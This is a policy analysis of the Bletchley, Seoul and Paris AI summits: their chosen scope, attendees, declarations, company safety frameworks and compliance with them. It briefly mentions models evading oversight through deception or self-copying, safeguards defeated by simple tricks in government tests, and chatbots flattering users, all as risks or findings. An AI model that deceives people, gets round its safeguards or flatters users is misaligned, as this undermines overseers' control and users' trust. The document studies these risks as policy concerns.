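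The same history could support different lessons. In an interview with The Star, historian Chris Smith objects to the idea that a few eccentric "boffins" won the war with bits of wire. Almost 10,000 people worked at Bletchley, three-quarters of them women, in what Smith calls "basically a factory". A host could have used that version to argue for a large public workforce to check ordinary AI systems. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the summit's first day, draws another lesson in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He argues that Turing spent most of his government career protecting British systems from attack, and concludes that companies should build secure products and be liable when they don't.

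The summit also had no equivalent of the wartime enemy. Its official texts mostly used risk language and accused no state. Sunak came closest to threat language a week before the summit, when he quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). In the same speech, he told people not to lose sleep over that risk and said some experts thought it would never happen.

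### How the subject narrowed

In 2018 a House of Lords committee proposed an AI summit in London to discuss the ethical use of AI, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). The committee thought that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. Five years later, Britain held a summit mainly about extreme risks. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and the heads of leading developers had signed a public warning about the risk of extinction.

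The table below combines the account by Ritchie and colleagues with the dates of UK government announcements.

| Date in 2023 | Event | Subject at that point |
|---|---|---|
| April | Government announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce | British capability and wide adoption of reliable models |
| May | Heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI meet Sunak, discuss existential risk and argue that Britain could lead a summit | Extreme risk |
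| June | Sunak announces the summit; the taskforce turns towards safety under the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth | AI safety |
| 24 August | Government names Bletchley Park as the site | Safety "at the frontier" |
| 4 September | Government publishes five objectives | The most powerful systems, with biosecurity as the example |
| 25 September | Government publishes the scope paper | Misuse and loss of control |

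The meeting with the company heads took place about three months before the government announced the site, and that announcement already described the subject as the frontier of AI. Bletchley's associations are therefore unlikely to have led officials to choose catastrophic risk. More plausibly, the developers' warnings helped set the subject and the government then found a suitable backdrop. Sunak himself gave the warnings as a reason, arguing that leaders had to take such risks seriously when so many of the biggest developers did.

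The scope paper defined AI safety broadly, as preventing and reducing harm from AI, including psychological and economic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. Officials then narrowed the scope to harms "most likely to be realised at the frontier", and from those chose misuse and loss of control. The UK government acknowledged that frontier systems could also cause bias, misinformation and job losses, so officials could not exclude these harms on that criterion alone. They relied on their other reason, that existing forums were dealing with them.

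The paper's misuse category covered only misuse by "non-state actors". CSIS notes that the discussion of cybersecurity at Bletchley kept to this limit, while officials and experts in Washington were worrying about Chinese espionage and disinformation. Britain had invited China, and an argument over state hacking could have ended the cooperation Britain wanted. Military AI also got little time, and the British chair's summary only referred to a separate summit on the subject.

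### Where "frontier AI" came from

Critics often said that OpenAI had invented the term "frontier AI". Infosecurity Magazine traced it to a white paper of 6 July 2023, and Jack Stilgoe, a researcher on science and society at University College London, made the same claim. The paper had OpenAI co-authors, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, pointed out that most of its authors worked elsewhere.

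The phrase "frontier AI" predates the Bletchley Park summit. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog article, cites its use in *China Daily* in March 2018, when China's science minister spoke of training experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". Chinese researchers used it in a 2019 article on medicine. In these examples "frontier" meant advanced, and the subject was often privacy, employment or the ethics of healthcare.

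The July 2023 paper made danger part of the definition of frontier AI, describing it as highly capable models that "could possess dangerous capabilities" severe enough to threaten public safety. Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In September the British government renamed its team the Frontier AI Taskforce. Markus Anderljung, lead author of the July paper, also co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, whose account of why the term proved useful therefore comes partly from someone who promoted it.

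The government used two meanings of "frontier AI" within a month. It adopted the definition based on danger when it renamed the taskforce, but the scope paper defined the term by comparison with the best existing models. The most advanced model in the world could be harmless and still meet the scope paper's definition, so delegates could debate how dangerous frontier AI was. The taskforce's definition leaves much less to debate because it excludes models that could not be dangerous.

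### The guests and the argument over China

The UK government's guest list names 27 other governments, seven multilateral organisations, and 46 academic and civil society bodies. It also names 40 companies and related organisations, half of them headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

Clifford said corporate places would go to companies "building the most powerful models", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). He denied trying to "pull up the drawbridge" and said the aim was to scrutinise those companies properly. The final list was broader and included the chipmaker Nvidia, Sony and the defence company Helsing. But executives of medium-sized technology companies complained that they could not get in, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety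 testing* (2023).

Britain invited critics of its approach. The guest list included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which all work on harms from existing systems, as well as the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign on catastrophic risk. It included no trade unions, so the organisations that represent workers affected by AI could not speak at Bletchley, although researchers who study discrimination and surveillance could.

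The most disputed invitation went to China. Liz Truss asked Sunak, her successor, to withdraw it, and Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reports criticism from others in his party. According to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak*, Truss argued that no reasonable person expected China to honour an agreement made at such a summit. Sunak answered that a serious strategy had to involve all the leading AI powers. Ritchie and colleagues report that his team thought any agreement would mean far less without China.

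Britain's solution was to divide the summit. On the first day, China took part fully and signed the declaration, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired a roundtable. According to the roundtable's published summary, nobody can withdraw an openly released model once it proves dangerous. China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, called for AI technologies to be shared on open-source terms, the South China Morning Post reported. China could therefore accept Britain's description of the danger while preferring open-source sharing, a remedy that other participants distrusted.

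The second day was for "like-minded" governments. Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph, but China's science ministry later said he had attended the leaders' meeting, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. Some observers thought Britain wanted to present a united front. Wu was also junior to the other participants, so protocol may partly explain his absence from the pictures. China did not join the agreement on testing models, and the ministry would not say why.

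Even supporters of the summit disagreed about Sunak's conversation with Elon Musk afterwards. Martin thought the summit a very good idea but called the interview "silly". Baines, in *The AI Safety Summit*, defended Musk's involvement, arguing that technology companies, rather than governments, have the "practical firepower". According to Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Musk described China's involvement as "essential", which was useful to Sunak. But Musk also owned xAI, one of the ten companies in the testing agreement, and Sunak had given him a prominent platform to discuss the risks of his own industry.

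### Harris widens the meaning of safety

On the afternoon of 1 November, while delegates were meeting at Bletchley, the American vice president gave a speech at the United States embassy in London, published as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She accepted that AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity, then described an elderly man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same question about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and about a father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition.

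Harris kept the word "safety" but broadened it to cover the "full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity down to threats to individuals and institutions. Governments could therefore object to the scope Britain had set without rejecting the summit's title.

Her announcements matched the wider definition. Thirty countries had joined an American commitment on the responsible use of military AI, a subject that Britain had left to other forums. Ten philanthropic foundations had committed $200 million for purposes including protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. She also announced the United States AI Safety Institute. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* reported British officials' denial that the speech would overshadow the summit. Harris spoke on the summit's opening day at the embassy, a few miles from the British government's offices, where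 Britain did not control the stage, audience or programme.

### The case against the narrow scope

More than 100 organisations and individuals made a similar complaint in an open letter two days before the summit. The Trades Union Congress, the campaign group Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes its description of a "closed door event" that paid too much attention to remote risks. The signatories pointed to workers fired by algorithm, loan applicants profiled by postcode, and discredited predictive policing. AI Now and Mozilla signed although both were invited to the summit, which is consistent with the letter's complaint that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited".

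In the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, Abby Burke, the group's policy manager, said that UK government bodies were already using AI and automated decisions in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". She thus counted governments among the causes of harm, which the British frame did not. The scope paper attributed the danger to malicious users or the models themselves, and presented governments as the source of the remedy.

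The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that a focus on frontier AI risked missing solutions as well as harms. Stilgoe suggested other priorities: election misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights, privacy and the rights of creators.

In *Gender is the missing frontier at the UK's AI Safety Summit*, Swali (2023) noted that the programme mentioned global inequalities but not gender. She cited AI models for predicting liver disease that missed it more often in women than in men. She argued that gender belonged inside the British categories of risk, since misuse of frontier AI could include deepfakes made to harass women, and biological weapons can damage fertility. If she is right, Britain could have discussed many present harms while keeping its focus on the most capable models.

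The government replied that other forums already covered these subjects, which was partly true. The Council of Europe was negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy that would bind its parties, whereas nobody at Bletchley proposed a binding agreement. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, which has a very wide membership, had a recommendation on AI ethics. The G7 had committed itself to projects on disinformation and elections.

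However, nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, according to CSIS. The summit was one of the few small meetings where these governments sat with the United States and the leading developers, but its scope left little room for bias and job losses. The case for leaving these risks to other processes was also weak within Britain. Officials said their recent policy paper on AI regulation dealt with the excluded risks, but Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law, objected that the paper "makes no regulatory changes". A host can reasonably leave a harm to another process, but it should be able to say what that process will do.

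Whether attention to catastrophe actually reduced action on present harms is a separate question, which needs evidence from after the summit.

### What governments signed

Defenders of the summit could also point to the declaration, in which governments called human rights, fairness, bias mitigation and privacy "critically important" issues and affirmed the urgency of addressing them. Baines therefore exaggerates when she writes that the threats from existing uses of AI are "conspicuous by their absence".

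The Bletchley Declaration uses stronger language about frontier risks than about fairness, bias and privacy. Governments "welcome" existing forums' efforts on fairness, bias and privacy and recognise that these issues need attention, but they "resolve to intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks. They also set an agenda for frontier risks, which is to build shared scientific evidence and develop risk-based national policies. The UK government's published text has no equivalent agenda for bias or privacy. Disinformation appears in both contexts because governments described it as a problem that frontier systems might amplify.

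Even the frontier commitments are so loose that almost any government or company could have signed them without changing its policy. Governments agreed to collaborate "as appropriate" and accepted that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances and law. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged those developers to be open about their plans.

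The warning is also milder than press coverage of the summit suggested. The word "catastrophic" appears once, and "existential" and "extinction" never do. The danger is only "potential" and comes from capabilities that nobody fully understands. This uncertainty helps explain how the text could satisfy the three camps Martin saw at Bletchley: people who feared for humanity's survival, optimists such as Meta's representatives, and a middle group that saw several separate, manageable problems.

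Governments had agreed the declaration before they arrived. Britain published it on the morning of 1 November, before the roundtables began and several hours before Harris spoke. The atmosphere of the house and the arguments there could not have altered the wording, but officials knew the summit's title and site while they were negotiating.

The discussions went further than the text on both future risks and present harms. Participants in the loss-of-control roundtable concluded that current models "do not present an existential risk", but they could not rule one out for future models and raised the possibility of pausing some kinds of development. In the society roundtable, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants used the same language for present harms, calling them an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality".

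On both days, participants also discussed requiring developers to prove a model is safe before releasing it, testing models during training, and fitting AI in critical infrastructure with an infallible off-switch. The UK government recorded these ideas for later summits, but no government committed to any of them.

### What the summit produced

Bletchley Park had little influence on the creation of Britain's AI Safety Institute. Sunak announced the institute at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, six days before the summit opened, and the government launched it on 2 November by converting the existing taskforce. Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* that the taskforce's safety research moved to the institute, while the technology ministry kept the work of finding uses for AI in public services.

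The institute's remit was wider than the summit's scope. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the government said the institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control. Its first task was to be ready to test the next generation of models before their release. The institute has since changed its name but has outlasted the government that created it. In spring 2026, the institute, known as AISI, reported on the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and chatbots' tendency to flatter their users.

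The American institute came from Harris's embassy speech and President Biden's wider AI policy, so it did not depend on the Bletchley Park venue or the scope Britain chose for the summit. The summit may have affected its timing. Martin describes the summit as a "forcing function" that led Washington to publish its most detailed AI policy just beforehand. That is plausible, since officials often finish documents before a large meeting, but it is one attendee's inference.

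The testing arrangement depended more on the summit's narrow scope. The participating governments and companies supported tests of new models before and after release. Only a few companies were building frontier models, so their executives could meet in a small group with a few governments. A summit about all harmful uses of AI would have had to include employers, banks, police forces and welfare agencies, and could hardly have reached a similar agreement in an afternoon.

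The commitments on testing were modest. The UK government's statement says that governments "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in testing, but it sets no date, standard for passing or penalty. Axios noted that it was unclear which models would undergo tests, or when. Amba Kak, the head of AI Now and one of three civil society representatives at the second day's talks, praised the commitment to testing before release but warned that the arrangement could further entrench the dominance of a handful of companies.

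The influence of the scope is clearest in the scientific report, because officials wrote the scope into its mandate. Governments asked for a review of research on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, to be led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) specified a "narrowly defined scope" and ruled out policy recommendations. The review would summarise existing research and suggest priorities for more. Sunak compared the plan to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but Britain alone commissioned Bengio and provided the staff. A draft was ready for the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the project became known as the International AI Safety Report.

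Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others also announced £80 million for AI development work with a focus on Africa, which participants welcomed. The announcement had little to do with the summit's main scope and would have suited a summit with a broad development agenda at least as well.

China's signature may also have depended on the declaration's scope. China could sign a text about terrorists and uncontrolled machines without admitting anything about its own conduct. It would have found a text on surveillance or state hacking much harder to sign, and without China, Sunak could not have claimed an agreement among all the leading AI powers.

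None of these results depended on holding the summit at Bletchley Park. The site gave ministers good material for speeches and probably helped them attract press coverage, but no participant has described changing a position because of it. Its most direct effect was on the number of guests. Clifford gave the venue's small size as one reason for inviting only about 100 people, which meant "very tough decisions about invitations", as UKTN reported. His other reason was that the government wanted a tightly focused discussion, which it could have had in any building by inviting fewer people.

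## Seoul, 2024: a wider title and more specific safety commitments

Six months after Bletchley, Britain and South Korea held a follow-up meeting, and the AI Safety Summit became the AI Seoul Summit. Safety was now one of three goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. Ministers still described the dangers of AI models more exactly than governments had at Bletchley, and AI companies made promises specific enough for outsiders to check, even though the new name suggested that governments would pay less attention to those dangers.

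### A "mini summit" at a research institute

The plan for a small meeting dates from the week after Bletchley. In *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT described a "mini virtual summit" that would review progress and prepare the agenda for the next full summit. The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, still called the meeting the next AI Safety Summit. He said officials would work on a framework for safety testing and on research institutes, so this technical agenda seems older than the wider title.

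President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak co-chaired the leaders' session online on 21 May 2024. They had invited the leaders of the G7, Singapore and Australia, along with the heads of international organisations and large AI companies. The next day Lee and Michelle Donelan hosted ministers in person at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology, a government-funded research institute in Seoul. South Korea's foreign ministry ran a separate AI Global Forum there the same day, with mostly the same participants, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*.

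Expectations for Seoul were low. A Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah, *Second global AI safety summit faces thorny questions, less crowd* (2024), quoted an analyst who thought governments would struggle to go beyond Bletchley. CSIS later confirmed that attendance had fallen and saw some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made the first summit distinctive.

There is little sign that the hosts chose KIST for its associations, although a laboratory campus suits a meeting about testing. In his *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Yoon talked about South Korea's "Digital Bill of Rights", a 2023 set of principles for digital technology, and the AI safety institute he planned to open, but he did not mention KIST.

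South Korea presented itself as a rising AI power that could help write the rules. Yoon's science adviser, Park Sang-wook, told reporters that the summit would help the country become one of the world's top three in AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office*. At Bletchley, the Korean delegation had told other governments that it favoured minimal regulation to avoid holding back industry. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* notes that South Korea's draft AI law failed to pass before the Seoul summit.

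### Three government texts

Governments endorsed three texts over the two days, all of them non-binding. The Australian government has published them together.

| Text | Who endorsed it | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals"; national rules that work together |
| Seoul Statement of Intent, annexed to the Declaration | The same leaders | Cooperation on testing methods and data; an international network of safety institutes |
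| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Severe risks and thresholds; support for innovation; wider access to AI |

At Bletchley, governments named biotechnology and cybersecurity as areas of particular concern. In their Seoul text, ministers were more specific about the dangers. They wrote that a model might meaningfully help non-state actors with "the development, production, acquisition or use of chemical or biological weapons", or with delivering them. They also wrote that a model might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit human permission.

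Ministers then planned to identify thresholds, which are points fixed in advance at which a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, a developer might decide that a model has crossed a threshold if it enables a novice to complete laboratory steps they could not manage with a search engine. Ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, but they set no threshold themselves.

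None of the three Seoul texts uses the word "catastrophic". Ministers replaced it with descriptions that a laboratory could test, so a researcher who counted the word would wrongly conclude that governments had grown less worried since Bletchley. Ministers also kept a limit from the British scope paper by mentioning only non-state actors in the passage on weapons.

China sent officials to the ministers' session but did not endorse the statement. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada implies that Chinese representatives signed, but the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* does not list China among the signatories. The hosts had not invited China to the leaders' session. A South Korean official explained that the hosts had discussed invitations mainly among those who attended the equivalent session at Bletchley, where China's role had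 been ambiguous.

Neither government gave a public reason for China's absence from the statement. Ministers presented their text as carrying out priorities that leaders had discussed the day before without China, which may have made it less attractive to Beijing. Its more specific description of the dangers may also have been harder to accept than Bletchley's general warning. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, are also missing from the Seoul one, while Mexico and New Zealand are new supporters.

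### What the wider agenda added

South Korea's influence is easiest to trace in the section on innovation. Lee had promoted low-power AI chips at Bletchley in November 2023. Six months later, ministers encouraged companies to use such chips, and The Asia Business Daily featured them in its headline on the agreement, *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors*. One of the two ministerial sessions covered safety and the other covered sustainability and resilience, so ministers had separate time for South Korea's interests.

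The host also gave companies a separate text on broader aims. At the AI Global Forum, 14 companies adopted the Seoul AI Business Pledge, which covers responsible development and the fair sharing of benefits. The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024) names Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Samsung among them. Putting these aims in a separate text may have helped to keep the companies' safety commitments narrow and precise.

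The wider agenda added less on present harms. Ministers promised to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", including those from current models, in words close to those Kamala Harris had used in London. But the words "bias", "discrimination" and "disinformation" appear in none of the three texts, although governments had affirmed fairness and bias mitigation at Bletchley. The texts also offer little to someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm. "Inclusivity" mostly meant spreading the benefits of AI through education, joint research and help for developing countries.

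These issues were omitted even though participants discussed them at the summit. Yoon warned about deepfakes and fake news in his opening remarks. Participants in the sustainability session talked about jobs and mass-produced false information, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024). After the summit, experts and campaigners interviewed for Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* still questioned who was included and which risks were given priority.

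### Did the modest setting help?

A small meeting can leave more room for technical work. Organizers have fewer photo opportunities to plan when leaders attend by video, and participants in an interim review can expect to be asked what they have done since the last summit. The science ministry's early plan fits this explanation, as does a senior presidential official's prediction of "noticeable progress" in defining risks and ways to assess them, reported in The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024). But neither the ministry nor the official credited the small format, so the evidence is only circumstantial.

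Continuity with Bletchley is a stronger explanation. Britain co-chaired the summit, and Donelan called the results "Phase Two of our AI Safety agenda". Officials also had more material than at Bletchley, including the interim scientific report. Just before the summit, Britain's AI Safety Institute published its first test results, on five unnamed language models. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that none could carry out long, complex tasks without human supervision, and that simple tricks defeated the safeguards of all five.

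The conversation at KIST probably contributed little to the wording of the ministerial statement. Nine of the 27 countries that endorsed it, among them Italy, Kenya and Mexico, are missing from the Japanese ministry's list of main participants. Their governments seem to have approved the text from a distance, which suggests that officials had settled most of it beforehand. No other summit in the series has had such a small format or the same pair of hosts, so it is hard to separate the effect of the setting from that of British involvement.

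### What the companies promised

On the first day, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit and to publicly explain any later changes of approach. They also affirmed a list of existing good practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses and labelling AI-generated images and sound. The eight numbered clauses below follow the text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents.

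| Clause | What each company undertook to do | Room for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release | It considers outside tests "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and monitor how close its models are | It chooses the thresholds, with advice from "trusted actors" |
| III | Explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including by protecting unreleased models from theft | It chooses the safeguards |
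| IV | Set procedures for models that reach a threshold, and not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below it | It judges the remaining risk itself |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to carry out clauses I–IV | No minimum amount |
| VI | Assign staff, responsibilities and resources to the work | No outside check |
| VII | Publish how it is carrying out the commitments, and share sensitive details with governments | It can withhold some commercial or dangerous information |
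| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its compliance | It can answer that they don't |

Clause IV is far stronger than anything governments accepted, because it could require a company to abandon a product. The approach predated Seoul. Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

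The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese, so the commitments covered Chinese developers even though the Chinese government did not join the ministers' statement.

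Voluntary promises were already open to doubt. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain's institute the access to unreleased models they had agreed to at Bletchley. The British technology department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves" when asked when it would push for mandatory rules.

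### Who kept the promises

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that 12 of the 20 companies had done so by December 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that over half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, so most of these companies either published in the six weeks before the Paris summit or missed the deadline.

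METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In June 2026 Zhang and colleagues also counted eight companies that had not met their commitments, including all three Chinese signatories. Nationality does not explain these failures well, since Mistral is from France, which hosted the next summit, and Samsung is South Korean.

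Some published frameworks lack what clauses II and IV require. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The threshold count is generous because it includes xAI, which says only that it "may utilize" the thresholds it sets out.

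Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied a stricter standard in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scoring the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would reach 54%, so the difficulty of the criteria does not fully explain the low scores. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped to write the framework of G42, the third-highest scorer. They assessed the companies' documents, not their conduct.

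Companies can behave worse than their safety frameworks suggest. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of test results, despite promising in its framework to share those results. Grok 4 exceeded specific thresholds for cyber capabilities in an earlier draft of the framework, and xAI left those thresholds out of the final version.

Companies can also weaken a framework after publishing it. Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. The company cited collective action problems, since a developer that stops alone may fall behind without making the world safer. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they give reasons, but this change is hard to reconcile with clause IV. METR's *Published company policies*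 lists four later versions of Anthropic's policy.

Later compliance will be harder to credit to Seoul. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A company that now publishes its first framework may be obeying that law rather than keeping its Seoul promise.

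## Paris, 2025: from safety to action and investment

France held the third summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Participants came from over 100 countries. In CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli interprets "action" as another word for AI adoption. She argues that the new name already showed that President Emmanuel Macron wanted to talk more about opportunity than risk.

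In a note to member states before the summit, the Council of the European Union had said the action there was meant to deliver "public goods", meaning science, solutions and standards that communities could use for their own needs. That description would cover a free dataset for translating a minority language but not a privately owned data centre. France pursued both kinds of action in Paris, and far more money went to projects like the data centre.

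### Five tracks and an Indian co-chair

Five working groups prepared the summit from mid-2024, with more than 700 participants. The Élysée's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* describes the groups' aims.

| Track | Problem that officials described | Remedy they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | A few private companies control the technology, and projects for the public good are scattered | A global platform for sharing data, open models and tools |
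| Future of work | AI is changing jobs faster than anyone is measuring | A network of observatories, and talks between employers and workers |
| Innovation and culture | AI is spreading unevenly, and creators may go unpaid | Faster adoption, with respect for copyright |
| Trust in AI | Malicious use, cyberattacks and manipulated information | Open technical tools and common standards |
| Global governance | Rules are piecemeal, and 119 countries belong to none of the main initiatives | Coordination of existing initiatives |

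Safety took up much less of the agenda than at Bletchley because it shared the trust track with false information and discrimination. The officials in charge of that track promised to address "serious risks" from malicious use and to review the safety commitments that companies had made in Seoul. Their description of the track does not mention loss of control.

India co-chaired the summit, sat on the steering committee and joined all five working groups. The Élysée said it did not want "just a conversation between the US and China", according to Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025). India's most visible role was in the governance group, which Abhishek Singh of its electronics and IT ministry led with the French diplomat Henri Verdier. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* reports that 29 states, six international organisations,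 seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations met for seven months. The group aimed to map the field and find points of consensus, not to draft rules. The work gave Indian officials experience of the process a year before their own summit.

### From science fiction to humanism

At Bletchley, Michelle Donelan had quoted a codebreaker's advice to take science fiction seriously. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, instead promised "a shift from science fiction to reality" in the Paris press kit, with a week of demonstrations to make AI less mysterious. At the opening ceremony she said it was "high time" for that shift, according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025).

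Bouverot did not name existential risk in either remark. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, wrote that the opening address dismissed it, in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Calling a danger science fiction gives a speaker a reason to spend the time on something else, even though it does not show that the danger is unlikely.

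In the press kit, Macron compared the rise of AI with the European Renaissance, when, he said, an idea of humanity emerged in which "machines were subordinate to the mind". He said France and Europe should now make sure that AI bears "the mark of humanism". He was presenting human control of machines as a question of values and culture, whereas British officials had presented it as a technical question for laboratories to investigate.

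He then moved from humanism to "sovereignty and strategic independence". He implied that Europe cannot build its values into AI if it relies on foreign companies for the technology, so supporting French companies is a way to defend humanism. The argument is incomplete because a French developer could also build a system that discriminates against job applicants or escapes its owner's control.

### Staging AI as progress

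Closing the first day, Macron (2025), in *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, said that the Grand Palais was finished in 1900, when France and Europe were embracing an age of progress, and that this was exactly what they needed again. His remark shows how he wanted the audience to see the building, but not why officials chose it. Officials also knew the palace could handle large crowds, because it had just hosted Olympic events.

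Around the two official days, France organised an "AI Action Week":

- Scientists met at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris on 6 and 7 February.
- Museums and artists held public events on AI and culture over the weekend.
- Companies and investors gathered for a Business Day at Station F, a centre for start-ups, on 11 February.
- On the same day, 250 to 300 AI developers and cybersecurity specialists were due to rehearse their response to attacks involving AI systems.

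The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) announced more than 100 events alongside the summit. Their range made AI look like part of ordinary scientific, artistic and business life. But Pillaudin (2025), in *Sommet IA : la culture au second plan*, wrote for a French art newspaper that art served mainly as a backdrop, and that the race to invest left little room for concrete announcements about culture.

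Macron advertised the summit with a montage of deepfakes, AI-generated videos that imitate real people. They showed his face in a 1980s disco clip, a hair tutorial and the television series *MacGyver*. He said the videos had made him laugh, then said AI could change healthcare and energy. In the BBC's *Macron shares his deepfakes for AI summit attention*, two experts warned that the joke could normalise deepfakes. The montage, which got millions of views, presented an existing harm as entertainment. A few months earlier, Macron himself had told the magazine *Variety* that deepfakes could be a form of harassment and could upset democracies.

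Macron promised to adopt "the Notre-Dame de Paris strategy" for data centres and for bringing AI products to market. France had reopened the cathedral in December 2024, five years after a fire, and he proposed the same approach for AI: set a deadline, simplify the procedures, put one person in charge and deliver. The comparison presents AI as a building project and slow procedure as the main obstacle. It suits data centres reasonably well, since a government can decide where to put them and how long the permits should take, but it suits the approval of AI products less well, because a check may be meant to establish whether a product should go on sale at all.

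### The investment announcements

The summit's largest numbers were sums of money.

| Purpose | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres and other AI projects in France | €109 billion | French and foreign private investors |
| A 1-gigawatt data centre | €50 billion | United Arab Emirates |
| AI across the European Union | €200 billion | €150 billion from companies and investors, €50 billion through the European Commission |
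| An open-source European AI model | €37.4 million | European Union |

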